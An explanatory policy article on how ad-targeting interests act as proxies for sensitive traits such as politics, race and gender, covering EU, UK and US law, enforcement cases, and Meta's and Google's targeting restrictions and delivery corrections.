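The law firm Baker McKenzie describes telling ordinary data from sensitive data as a key challenge under Article 9, and according to a note on LexBlog, it is unclear where to draw the line. The note's example, a donation to a political party that could reveal the donor's politics, is fairly easy to classify. Website visits are harder because, according to Barczentewicz in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2*, the Court gave little guidance on when they reveal sensitive data.

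Broad protection may also do little to help people. Bird & Bird, commenting on the pharmacy ruling, doubted that requiring explicit consent for an online order would protect customers better, and warned that consent could become a tick-box exercise. Someone who has to click "agree" to buy cough syrup, groceries and hiking boots is unlikely to read a request that matters more.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in its 2021 guidelines on social media targeting that a single visit to a place religious people often go to is not normally sensitive data. The Board said the visit can become sensitive data if a company combines it with other data or uses it for a purpose that depends on the person's religion. In another example, a platform combines a woman's profile, likes and browsing to put her in a category called "interested in left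 wing liberal politics". The Board considers this sensitive data, even if each input is harmless on its own.

This approach can be reconciled with the Court's statement that purpose is irrelevant, though the two seem to conflict. The Court stopped companies from escaping Article 9 by saying they never meant to learn anything sensitive, but it didn't say regulators must ignore a company's intent to do so. If a political party targets hunters because it wants to reach conservatives, that choice is evidence that the label reveals something about their politics.

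### A party leader, hunting and gaming

A hypothetical example shows how three interest categories can differ as proxies for party support. Suppose a fifth of a platform's users support a right-wing party, and these supporters are 10 times as likely as other users to have its leader's name among their interests. Suppose they are also 2.6 times as likely to have an interest in hunting, the ratio Sapiezynski and colleagues found between Republicans and Democrats for *Duck Dynasty*, and 1.1 times as likely to have an interest in gaming, the ratio for "console gamers" and Trump voters based on gender alone.

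| Interest | Representation ratio | Share of the category who support the party | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The party leader's name | 10 (assumed) | 71% | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Hunting | 2.6 | 39% | Sensitive | Probably not |
| Console gaming | 1.1 | 22% | Sensitive only if any correlation counts | Not sensitive |

An interest in a politician can count as sensitive data even though it doesn't prove support for him, since people who argue with his posts can get the label too. Opposing a politician is also a political opinion, and the Court has said that the information needn't be correct. Even the European Data Protection Board's middle position covers the label, because its subject is politics.

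Hunting is the hard case because most people in the category don't support the party, yet they are about twice as likely to support it as the average user. Treating the label as political data seems excessive when a shop uses it to sell waterproof jackets, but a party that uses it to find voters is using it as a proxy for political opinion.

The answer may also change when hunting is one label among many. If a second interest has the same ratio and is unrelated to hunting within each group of voters, 63% of people with both interests would support the party. Platforms assign each user hundreds of labels, so a regulator could accept that hunting alone reveals little and still find that the whole profile reveals a lot.

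Being in the "console gamers" category barely changes the odds that someone holds a particular political opinion. If a rise from 20% to 22% counted as revealing that opinion, owning a dog or living near a beach would count too.

A gaming label could still be sensitive because it may indicate ethnic origin. If one user in eight were Black, and an interest in online games were as skewed toward Black users as it was in North Carolina, 41% of people with the interest would be Black, about level with hunting and politics in the table. No comparable European figures seem to exist, but a platform can't declare a gaming label harmless without checking how each group uses that particular label.

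*Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* estimated in 2018 that Facebook had assigned at least one potentially sensitive interest to 73% of its EU users. The figure predates Meta's removal of openly sensitive categories, but it shows roughly how many people the rule can affect.

### Ads that consent can't make lawful

Under the GDPR, a platform can process sensitive data for advertising if the user explicitly consents. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that took full effect in February 2024, removes that option by banning ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates a person, such as predicting their interests. According to the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the law, the ban also covers profiling categories based on sensitive data.

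The Digital Services Act uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data, so it is also unclear whether the Act covers proxies. If an interest in hunting counts as revealing political opinions, Article 26(3) bars platforms from using it to select an audience for ads, even among users who agree. Otherwise, the article doesn't restrict its use. A broad reading of the definition therefore has much greater legal consequences for ads than for most other uses of data, and a regulator might hesitate to apply it to ordinary hobbies for that reason.

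The ban applies to the platform, so it could cover delivery optimisation as well as the advertiser's settings. A system that finds likely clickers may end up sorting people by politics, as happened when Ali and colleagues ran copies of Trump and Sanders ads. It is an open question whether a system "uses" political opinions when it works only from click data.

Article 26(3) is also limited to online platforms, which host content from their users, so it doesn't cover an ordinary news site that sells targeted ads. It exempts small companies as well. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and national regulators supervise the rest.

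### Political ads after October 2025

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads by or for political actors and ads designed to influence an election or legislation, so a charity's campaign for a climate law can qualify.

Under Article 18, an advertiser can use personal data to target or deliver a political ad online only if three conditions are met. The data must come from the person concerned, that person must have given explicit consent to its use specifically for political advertising, and the targeting can't involve profiling that uses special categories of data. Campaigns also can't target people they know to be at least a year below voting age. The law covers delivery as well as targeting, which closes a loophole that a rule covering only targeting settings would have left.

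The condition on where the data come from rules out much of what American campaigns do. A European party can't buy a list from a data broker and upload it as a custom audience. It is less clear whether inferred interests meet the condition. Regulators have generally accepted that observing a user's clicks counts as collecting data from that person, but a label like "interested in hunting" is the platform's own inference from those clicks.

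A campaign that obtained all the consents could probably still select "console gamers", because the label reveals next to nothing about politics. Selecting "hunting" would be legally risky, and selecting a party leader's name would be illegal. A contextual ad on a games website, like the Harris campaign's on IGN, would avoid the problem if the site showed it to every visitor, because the campaign would not be using personal data to choose its audience.

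Few campaigns have been able to test these distinctions on the largest platforms. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop showing political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty. Its ban also covers ads about social issues, so it affects charities and campaign groups that never mention a party.

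The withdrawal depends on platforms recognising political ads. Journalists and election monitors have since reported ads getting past Meta's checks, including in Hungary before its 2026 election. An advertiser who doesn't declare an ad as political also doesn't ask for the special consent, so the ads that get through have the least protection. Google also removed past European political ads from its dedicated archive, which makes it harder for researchers to compare campaigns before and after the law.

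The Digital Services Act, another EU law, partly fills that gap. It requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of all ads, political or not, for a year after they last appeared. Platforms must include the main criteria each advertiser used to target or exclude particular groups. Several of the enforcement cases began because outsiders could read such records.

### What regulators have done

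The clearest decision concerns the European Commission's own ads. In September 2023, the Commission bought ads on X to promote its proposed law on detecting child abuse material in private messages. According to noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, the Commission's settings excluded people interested in terms including Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni, the party Alternative für Deutschland and "Christian".

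noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In December 2024 the Supervisor found that the Commission had unlawfully processed special category data and issued a reprimand. The institutions have their own data protection law, but its list of sensitive data matches the GDPR's. The decision supports the view that names of politicians are sensitive, and that excluding people by such terms counts as much as selecting them. It offers less help with hunting, because nearly all of these keywords were openly political or religious.

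A case against Austria's postal service better tests whether a statistical guess can count as sensitive data. Austrian Post had used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, and one man objected when he learned that it had linked him to a party he didn't support. In 2021, Austria's Supreme Court upheld an order against the practice, treating the estimates as special category data. But Austrian Post had labelled its estimates as party affinity, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a company sells the underlying data and leaves the advertiser to infer political views.

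In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertising companies without valid consent. The authority reasoned that using Grindr strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority. Grindr challenged the fine and lost. According to a 2026 headline on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record penalty over sensitive Grindr data.

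German parties have targeted ads using weaker clues to political opinions. During the 2021 election campaign, the television programme *ZDF Magazin Royale* and the campaign group Who Targets Me collected Facebook ads and their targeting settings. The liberal FDP had shown people with environmental interests an ad promising more climate protection, and frequent travellers an ad opposing bans and restrictions. In March 2023, noyb filed complaints against six other parties, including the CDU, the SPD and the Greens, over their Facebook targeting in the same election. The complaints are allegations. A label such as "frequent traveller" also reveals far less about someone's politics than a party's name does, so the two might well differ in whether they count as sensitive data.

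In February 2024, civil society groups complained that advertisers could target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, and that some groups' names or subjects could reveal sensitive traits. The European Commission asked LinkedIn for information the next month, and in June the company said it would no longer let advertisers use group membership to target people in the EU. The Commission welcomed the change but never ruled on whether the practice had been illegal, so the case set no precedent for other platforms.

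In July 2025, a coalition including AI Forensics, a research group, and European Digital Rights, a network of privacy organisations, filed a complaint about X under the Digital Services Act. Using X's ad archive, they argued that well-known brands had used keywords connected to politics, religion, health and sexual orientation to target or exclude people. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Act, but for other failings, including the poor quality of the ad archive, which outsiders need to spot sensitive keywords.

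### The attempt to narrow the definition

The Commission came close to replacing the broad reading. In November 2025 it was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make EU digital law simpler and cheaper to follow. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes a leaked draft that would have limited Article 9's extra protection to data that directly reveal a trait. An interest in hunting would no longer have counted as sensitive, and platforms could have argued that an interest in a named politician doesn't directly reveal a political opinion.

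The final proposal, published on 19 November, left the definition of sensitive data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The outcome was less welcome for companies, and Skadden's *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025) lists the Court's broad interpretation among the problems the package fails to address.

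The proposal could still affect interest targeting because it would stop treating information as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An advertising firm that holds only a device number and a list of interests might then claim that the GDPR, including Article 9, didn't apply to it. National governments have rejected this change. The position they agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

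The Commission also proposed an exception for artificial intelligence. According to a Council of the EU note, it would cover companies that develop or operate AI and end up with sensitive data they did not aim to process, if they put safeguards in place. Stevens & Bolton reports that the EU's data protection bodies welcomed the idea with conditions and asked for a clearer scope.

An ad platform might try to use this exception for its delivery software, which can sort people by politics without anyone intending it. If that argument succeeded, a company's aim would matter again, even though the Court has ruled that it doesn't. Political profiling in ads should still be prohibited, because the Digital Services Act has its own ban and the exception would not take political opinions off the list of special categories. Regulators would still have to decide whether the software's patterns amount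 to using political opinions.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February. The Council and Parliament can start negotiating only after that. Until they finish, the Court's three rulings remain the best guide to what counts as sensitive.

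### Guesses in Britain and America

Britain kept the GDPR's list of sensitive data when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats inferences differently. It considers how certain an inference is and whether the company is drawing it deliberately. If a company can infer a trait with reasonable certainty, the data are probably sensitive. If it could only make an "educated guess", the data are not sensitive unless the company intends to treat people differently because of the guess.

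On this approach, a shop could advertise jackets to hunters without processing special category data, but a party that targeted hunters to reach conservatives could not claim to be avoiding such data. This is more workable than either extreme reading of EU law, though it depends on finding out why an advertiser chose a category. The EU rulings described here came after Brexit and don't bind British courts, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) noted when it reported on the Lithuanian case. British courts can still take them into account.

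In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets registered political parties process people's political opinions for campaigning, subject to safeguards such as a person's right to tell them to stop. A party can therefore lawfully hold an estimate of how somebody will vote in circumstances where a retailer couldn't.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. Many states have passed privacy laws that list types of sensitive data, but the lists in California, Virginia and Colorado don't include political opinions.

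| Place | Political opinions on the list? | Ethnic origin on the list? | Gender on the list? | When a guess counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Yes | Yes | No | When data allow a deduction, even an uncertain one |
| UK | Yes | Yes | No | When it is reasonably certain, or the company acts on it |
| California | No | Yes | No | When data reveal the trait; users can limit use if the business draws inferences |
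| Colorado | No | Yes | No | When a company uses the inference to indicate the trait |
| Virginia | No | Yes | No | When data reveal the trait; the law has no separate rule on inferences |

Colorado's rules address proxies most directly. They define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Browsing history might not be sensitive in itself, but it becomes sensitive when a company uses it to work out someone's sexual orientation. Companies generally need consent to make such inferences. An advertiser would be at risk under the rule if it selected R'n'B fans to reach Black users, but not if it selected *Duck Dynasty* fans to reach Republicans.

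California lets users limit how businesses use their sensitive data, but only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business's own inferences about a consumer are personal information. A Californian could therefore ask a platform for a list of the interests it has assigned to her, even though state law wouldn't treat a label for her political party as sensitive.

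Washington State goes further, but only for health. Its My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health, and lists "proxy" data as an example. The interest "Sugar substitute", which Medtronic used to advertise its insulin pen, fits that description. A company that now used this interest to identify people with diabetes in Washington would generally need their consent.

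## Which restrictions on targeting work?

Platforms have tried several restrictions, and each has left some way to sort people by proxy. When Facebook removed sensitive categories, many advertisers switched to similar ones. Google limits election ads to a short list of targeting criteria that excludes interests, but the limit doesn't apply to other ads. When Meta corrected its own ad delivery, test ads reached a more racially balanced audience, but they reached fewer people for the same money.

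### Removing categories

Facebook began restricting sensitive categories in 2017. Sapiezynski and colleagues compiled the changes up to 2024, and the last two rows come from later reports on Meta's ad tools.

| Date | What Facebook (later Meta) did |
| --- | --- |
| February 2017 | Moved to reject housing, job and credit ads that used ethnic affinity labels |
| November 2017 | Began a review of how advertisers used exclusion |
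| April 2018 | Removed thousands of categories from the exclusion tool |
| August 2018 | Removed 5,000 targeting options |
| March 2019 | Agreed to remove gender, age and related options from housing, job and credit ads |
| August 2020 | Removed the ethnic affinity labels for all ads |
| January 2022 | Removed options that referred to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation |
| March 2024 | Removed more options on sensitive topics |
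| March 2025 | Stopped advertisers from excluding people by interest in ordinary campaigns |
| January 2026 | Stopped ads that still used interests it had merged into broader ones |

The early changes were narrow. Landlords lost access to the ethnic affinity labels in 2017, but shoe companies could still use them to target ads until 2020.

The January 2022 removal covered every kind of ad, but The Markup found that it had missed some near-synonyms of the removed options. Advertisers could no longer select "Tea Party Patriots" or "Social justice", but they could still select "Tea party" and "Social change".

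Other proxies are harder to spot because their names don't mention the trait. Before the 2022 midterms, advertisers could still target people interested in The Shade Room, a media company that covers celebrity news for a mostly Black audience. This interest had a skew score of 0.88 towards Black voters over white voters, so a Black user was about 16 times as likely as a white user to have it. Speicher and colleagues had measured a ratio of about 7 for "African American affinity", one of the labels Facebook removed. Their comparison group was all other voters, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but advertisers still had a strong proxy for race.

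Facebook chose what to remove by asking which topics people might find sensitive. But a category's strength as a proxy depends on who is in it, which may not be clear from its name. Facebook also offered more than 50,000 interests, so an advertiser who lost one could usually find another. When The Markup sent Facebook examples such as "telenovela" and "RuPaul's Drag Race", the company removed those too. It declined to explain how it decides what counts as sensitive, and Sapiezynski and colleagues noted that it had never published which options it removed or kept.

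When Facebook removes an interest, users also lose some control, because the interest disappears from the settings where they can turn off ads on a topic and from the explanation of why they are seeing an ad. Someone who didn't want ads based on their ethnicity could once have looked for "Hispanic culture" and switched it off. Now they would have to guess that advertisers might use "Spanish language" instead.

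Restrictions on targeting can also make research harder. Researchers could once use Facebook's tools to see how many people of each ethnicity or political leaning followed a news outlet. Since the company removed those labels, they have had to upload voter lists, and only a few states record voters' race.

Merging interests can weaken a proxy, depending on which ones Meta merges. Suppose it combined "console gamers", which included 14.5% of men and 5.9% of women in 2018, with an unrelated category of phone gamers that included 10% of men and 11% of women. The new category would include 23% of men and 16% of women, and the representation ratio would fall from 2.46 to 1.4. If Meta instead merged "console gamers" with "motorcycles", which also leans male, the ratio would still be about 2.2.

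Ending exclusions by interest probably made little difference to fairness, because excluding one small category barely skews an audience. The change did benefit Meta, which reported that the median cost per conversion (a sale or other result the advertiser wants) improved by 22.6% without these exclusions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*. Advertisers can still exclude lists of people, and Meta gave them a dedicated tool for exclusions in August, according to *Meta adds dedicated ad exclusion audiences* (Hutchinson, 2026). One stated purpose of the tool is to avoid people a brand can't legally target.

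### Short lists of permitted criteria

A platform can instead permit only a few targeting criteria. Since 2019, Google has barred election advertisers from targeting by public voter records or political affiliation. According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, its rules allow targeting only by location, age and gender, not by interests or uploaded lists. A campaign therefore can't target *Duck Dynasty* fans on YouTube as a proxy for Republicans.

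The remaining targeting criteria are weaker guides to party. Only 55% of male voters chose Trump in 2024, whereas *Duck Dynasty* fans would be 72% Republican if the two parties were the same size. Location is the main gap in the restrictions, since a campaign can choose places where one party or ethnic group is common, as Future Coalition PAC did with ZIP codes in 2024.

Google's rule also depends on what the company calls political. *Rules of the Road* (Kurek, Harper and colleagues, 2024) compared seven platforms and found that Google's definition covered only candidates, parties and ballot measures, while others included issues such as abortion and climate change. An ad about abortion that mentions no candidate, party or ballot measure would presumably fall outside Google's limits.

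Meta limits housing, job and credit ads to a short list of targeting options and gives political advertisers much more freedom. The restricted advertisers can't select gender or ZIP code, and Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a developer guide, says their age range generally has to run from 18 to 65 and over. An older Meta guide says that labelling an ad as political doesn't affect its targeting.

The list of targeting options for employers was also too long. Venkatadri and Mislove's measurements showed that Facebook had removed gender but left many interests that could serve as proxies for it. A short list works only if someone has checked each option on it for skew.

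The simplest restriction is to refuse political ads, as TikTok and LinkedIn did in 2024. Both told Kurek and colleagues that the ads were expensive to moderate and that users didn't want them. Twitter banned political ads in 2019 but lifted the ban after it changed owners. Google, Meta, Reddit, Snap and X accepted political ads in 2024, and all placed some limits on targeting.

For the 2026 midterms, Meta kept its usual pause on new political ads in the final week. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*, reports that from 27 October to 3 November advertisers could run only ads that users had already seen. They could change an ad's budget, bid and end date but not its targeting. This stopped campaigns from choosing new proxies in the last days but left existing ones in place. A campaign could have prepared an ad aimed at deer hunters in mid-October, shown it to a few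 people and raised the budget a week later.

### Testing an audience before the ad runs

A platform could check who is in an ad's audience, regardless of the names of the targeting categories. It would calculate the fraction of each group that the advertiser's settings include, divide one fraction by the other, and refuse the ad if the ratio fell outside set limits. No large platform is known to do this, so the evidence comes from applying the test to audiences that researchers have measured.

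Speicher and colleagues proposed limits of 0.8 and 1.25 for their ratio. Sapiezynski and colleagues set no limit for their skew score. They sorted interests into three equal groups and called the top third, with scores of 0.063 or more, Republican-leaning. A score of 0.063 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.13, while Speicher's upper limit of 1.25 corresponds to a score of 0.11.

Among real interests, hunting had a skew score of 0.18 towards Republicans and NASCAR had 0.26, so a ratio limit of 1.25 would block both if the law treated party as a protected trait. Joe Rogan, the interest that Democrats most often excluded in 2022, had a score of 0.10 and a ratio of 1.22, so it would pass. It was a weak proxy for Republicans, perhaps because some people engage with Rogan to disagree with him.

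The table applies the 1.25 limit to gaming audiences for a job ad, using all American users as the comparison. The first five rows use Ali's figures for Facebook in 2018 and assume that separate interests are unrelated within each sex. The last row uses YouGov's survey of phone players and assumes that a platform has labelled them all correctly.

| Audience | Men included | Women included | Representation ratio | Result |
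| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Console gamers" | 14.5% | 5.9% | 2.46 | Blocked |
| "Game consoles" | 13.6% | 7.4% | 1.84 | Blocked |
| "Console gamers" or "motorcycles" | 27.8% | 12.4% | 2.2 | Blocked |
| "Console gamers" or an invented category with 3% of men and 10% of women | 17.1% | 15.3% | 1.1 | Allowed |
| Everyone except "console gamers" | 85.5% | 94.1% | 0.91 | Allowed |
| Weekly phone players | 50% | 55% | 0.91 | Allowed |

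The limit would not ban the gaming category outright. An employer could still use it by adding an interest that leans female, so that women had nearly the same chance as men of seeing the ad (fourth row). The test would also miss a landlord who excluded gamers to keep out young men (fifth row).

The results also depend on the trait. "Console gamers" would pass a test for party, but an interest in online games would fail badly on race if the ratio of 4.91 from North Carolina still held.

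Changing the relevant audience can reverse the result. Suppose a games studio said that only people who play on a console every week would want its job. In YouGov's survey, 29% of men and 12% of women played that often. If everyone Facebook labelled a console gamer played weekly, the category would include half of the men in that group and 49% of the women. The ratio would be 1.02, so the category that failed the test by a wide margin would now pass easily.

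If a platform let employers define the relevant audience, many of them could therefore choose a definition that made their targeting no longer look discriminatory. It would be safer to use all adult users as the default for job, housing and credit ads, and make the advertiser justify anything narrower.

Only the platform could run such a test on every ad, because it holds the demographic data. Meta has the gender that users report and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. Outsiders can test a few traits by uploading voter lists to Facebook, and Sapiezynski and colleagues expect the method to work on Google with small changes. Most voter files contain postal addresses, which TikTok and Twitter don't use to match people. In Europe, a platform that tested for political skew would have to process people's political opinions, which data protection law makes difficult.

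Publishing the results could also help advertisers find better proxies, which is why Sapiezynski and colleagues withheld their full list of skew scores. A platform could instead tell an advertiser only whether an audience passed, though a determined advertiser could still learn a lot by testing one interest after another.

Even a perfect test of the targeting settings would miss skew in who the platform then shows the ads to. Ali and colleagues gave all their job ads the same audience, and Facebook still showed the lumber ads almost entirely to men. Rijo describes a new Meta option that lets advertisers aim individual ads at one gender. If advertisers use it, a platform would also have to test each of those ads separately.

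### Correcting delivery

Meta's Variance Reduction System changes who sees an ad after it starts running. Meta built it under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department that required it only for housing ads, and later extended it to job and credit ads. Meta (2023) acknowledged at the launch that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even if the advertiser couldn't select age, gender or ZIP code.

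*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* sets out how it works. Meta first finds the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It works out each group's share of all the ad views that these people received, and this becomes the target. While the ad runs, the system compares the target with each group's share of the views so far:

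variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |target share − actual share|

If women get 40% of the views but should get 55%, then men get 60% but should get 45%. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the views would have to move from men to women.

The system then raises or lowers the ad's bid for each person by a multiplier. It receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance, but not the person's race or gender, and predicts which change would bring the ad closer to its target. In effect, it uses proxies for those traits to correct a skew that other software also created through proxies.

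The earlier auction example shows why the direction of the change matters. The employer bid $1 per click, and its ad reached 500 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women. If the system raised the bid for women to $1.33, the ad would reach 500 of each. If it cut the bid for men to 75 cents, the ad would reach 250 of each. The variance would be zero either way, but cutting the bid for men would mean that 250 fewer men saw the job and no more women did. This is called levelling down, and the settlement didn't forbid it.

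The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that rose during 2023. These are the ones for housing ads with more than 1,000 views:

| Limit | Share of ads within the limit by April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
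| Race or ethnicity, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Meta met the requirements for both sex and race from May to August 2024, according to a report by the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from data that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs, and Meta paid for the review.

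The 2025 audit provides more independent evidence. The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads for things like golf and hair products, and switched on the correction for one ad in each pair by declaring it a housing ad. Racial variance was above 10% for every uncorrected ad, but below 10% for all 18 corrected ads and below 5% for 15 of them.

Those figures make the system look slightly better than it is, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's target and estimated it from the average of the corrected ads. The audience still changed substantially. The Black share of the hair product ad's audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

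Ads with the correction reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Both groups saw less of the hair product ad in four of six pairs, so levelling down happened in practice. These were $20 ads aimed at North Carolina voters, and the effect on a large campaign could be different.

The system made much less difference for job and credit ads. When the researchers declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, close to the result with no correction. They tested only one ad this way, but the results were similar across three separate audiences. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job or credit ads.

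### What the correction leaves out

The system counts views rather than people, so showing a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero if the target were an even split. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. The researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads from 2024 to see how much this could matter, and found that the largest 19% received 78.9% of the views. If views of housing ads are similarly concentrated, Meta could have met an 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, but Guidehouse's checks weren't designed to detect this.

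The most important gap for interest targeting is that the system takes the advertiser's settings as given. If an employer could select an audience that was 67.5% male, and the men and women in it saw the same number of ads per person, the system would aim to give men 67.5% of the views, preserving the skew from the proxy. Meta therefore still has to keep skewed interests out of the targeting options for these ads.

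Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, also points out that the system covers race and gender but not traits such as disability or national origin, and that it doesn't check combined groups such as Black women. She argues that a better version would measure the number of people reached, cover education, insurance and health care, and consider what users say they want to see.

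Budget splitting, which sets aside part of an ad's budget for each group, may avoid the lower reach. In the audit's tests, it increased exposure for every group and reduced the advertiser's costs compared with Meta's system. Advertisers can also understand how it works, while Meta doesn't tell them how its correction changes their bids. But budget splitting requires someone to sort the audience by race beforehand, which Meta's system avoids doing for individuals.

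It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system or the same targets since the settlement's end date in June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five compliance reports, the latest updated in December 2024. Meta's correction of job and credit ads was voluntary even before the settlement ended.

### Publishing the targeting

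Disclosure lets outsiders find proxies and complain about them, though it doesn't block any ads. Facebook has kept a public archive of political ads since May 2018, and in May 2022 it added the interests each advertiser used. It reports these per advertiser, not per ad, with the number of ads that used each interest and that interest's share of the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a campaign ran two ads in a week, and the archive lists the interests "NPR" (the public radio network) and "Duck Dynasty". The campaign may have aimed one message at NPR listeners and a contradictory one at *Duck Dynasty* fans. Or it may have aimed both ads at both groups, to reach people across the political spectrum. The weekly total is the same either way, so a researcher can't tell which message went to whom.

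Ad archives are weakest for the ads that discrimination law covers. When Sapiezynski and colleagues studied Facebook's archive, it disclosed no targeting information for housing, job and credit ads, and it showed non-political ads only while they were running. European law now requires archives to keep ads longer. In the United States, no public record would show that an employer had targeted "console gamers".

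Meta's main argument against publishing each ad's targeting settings is privacy. Suppose the archive showed that an ad went only to people interested in "RuPaul's Drag Race", and a man commented on it. Anyone who saw the comment could infer that Facebook had assigned him that interest, and might guess his sexual orientation. The risk is greater when advertisers use proxies, because a harmless-looking label can then suggest something sensitive.

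Meta could reduce this problem without hiding the targeting. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest making people's reactions to political ads private by default, or visible only to friends. They also suggest that platforms publish how skewed each advertiser's audience is, which would give researchers the information they most need without listing the interests. Meta gives approved university researchers some information on individual ads, but Sapiezynski and colleagues didn't apply for access because they considered its conditions incompatible with academic freedom.

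In *Bad Ads*, a report for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, Riley (2025) argues that Meta should publish every category used for every ad, which would expose harmful targeting and deter some of it. There is some evidence that exposure helps. Facebook removed several proxies after The Markup asked about them, although the reporters had found the ads through a panel of users, not the archive. LinkedIn stopped advertisers in the EU from targeting people by group membership after a complaint. There is less evidence of deterrence, since political advertisers used thousands of interests in 2022 even though they knew the archive would list them.

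### Who loses from restrictions

Facebook has argued since 2018 that limits on political ads help incumbents and rich candidates. Small campaigns can't afford television, and Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) similarly describes online ads as a "cost effective way" for candidates to reach people.

The argument is plausible. Suppose a candidate for county office wants to reach 5,000 people who fish, one in twenty local users fishes, and 1,000 views cost $10. With an accurate label for fishing, showing each of them the ad once costs $50. If the campaign can target only by location, it has to show the ad to 100,000 people and pay $1,000.

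However, removing some categories while leaving the rest doesn't protect that candidate. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that a rich campaign can buy data and upload its own list, or hire analysts to find which interests still work as proxies. The small campaign loses the obvious category and has neither the data nor the analysts to replace it. If fairness between candidates is the aim, a platform should restrict uploaded lists along with interests, as Google has done. An established party would still have an advantage from its email lists and volunteers, but the ad platform wouldn't add to it.

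Restrictions also affect people trying to include a group. The consultant who recruits gay and bisexual men for SMASH Labs told The Markup that losing "LGBT culture" had made the work more complicated. An employer with few women on its staff can't aim a Facebook job ad at women, and a symmetrical limit of 1.25 would stop it from using interests to do so.

A rule could allow such outreach by judging all the ads for one vacancy together. If an employer ran one ad for everyone and a second on pages popular with women, women would have a better chance of seeing the job and men would still see it. An exception based only on the advertiser's stated purpose would be easier to abuse.

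The public seems to value targeted political ads less than advertisers do. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by Sapiezynski and colleagues, 77% of Americans said it was not very or not at all acceptable for platforms to use people's online activity to show them campaign ads. The same paper cites an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which messages tailored to a group were up to 70% more persuasive than the best untailored one, which gives campaigns a reason to want targeting and voters a reason to be wary of it.

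The most widely applicable objection to restricting advertisers is that it gives the platform more control. When Meta removed targeting options, it encouraged advertisers to use lookalike audiences and automated targeting instead. Those tools also skew audiences, and research cited by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook's explanations and user controls are less accurate for ads that rely on them. An employer who can no longer select "console gamers" may still get a mostly male audience. Facebook's Special Ad tool, which ignored gender, produced one audience that was 88% male. Limits on what advertisers can select therefore need to come with limits on how platforms deliver ads, but the only large-scale attempt to limit delivery may no longer be legally required.
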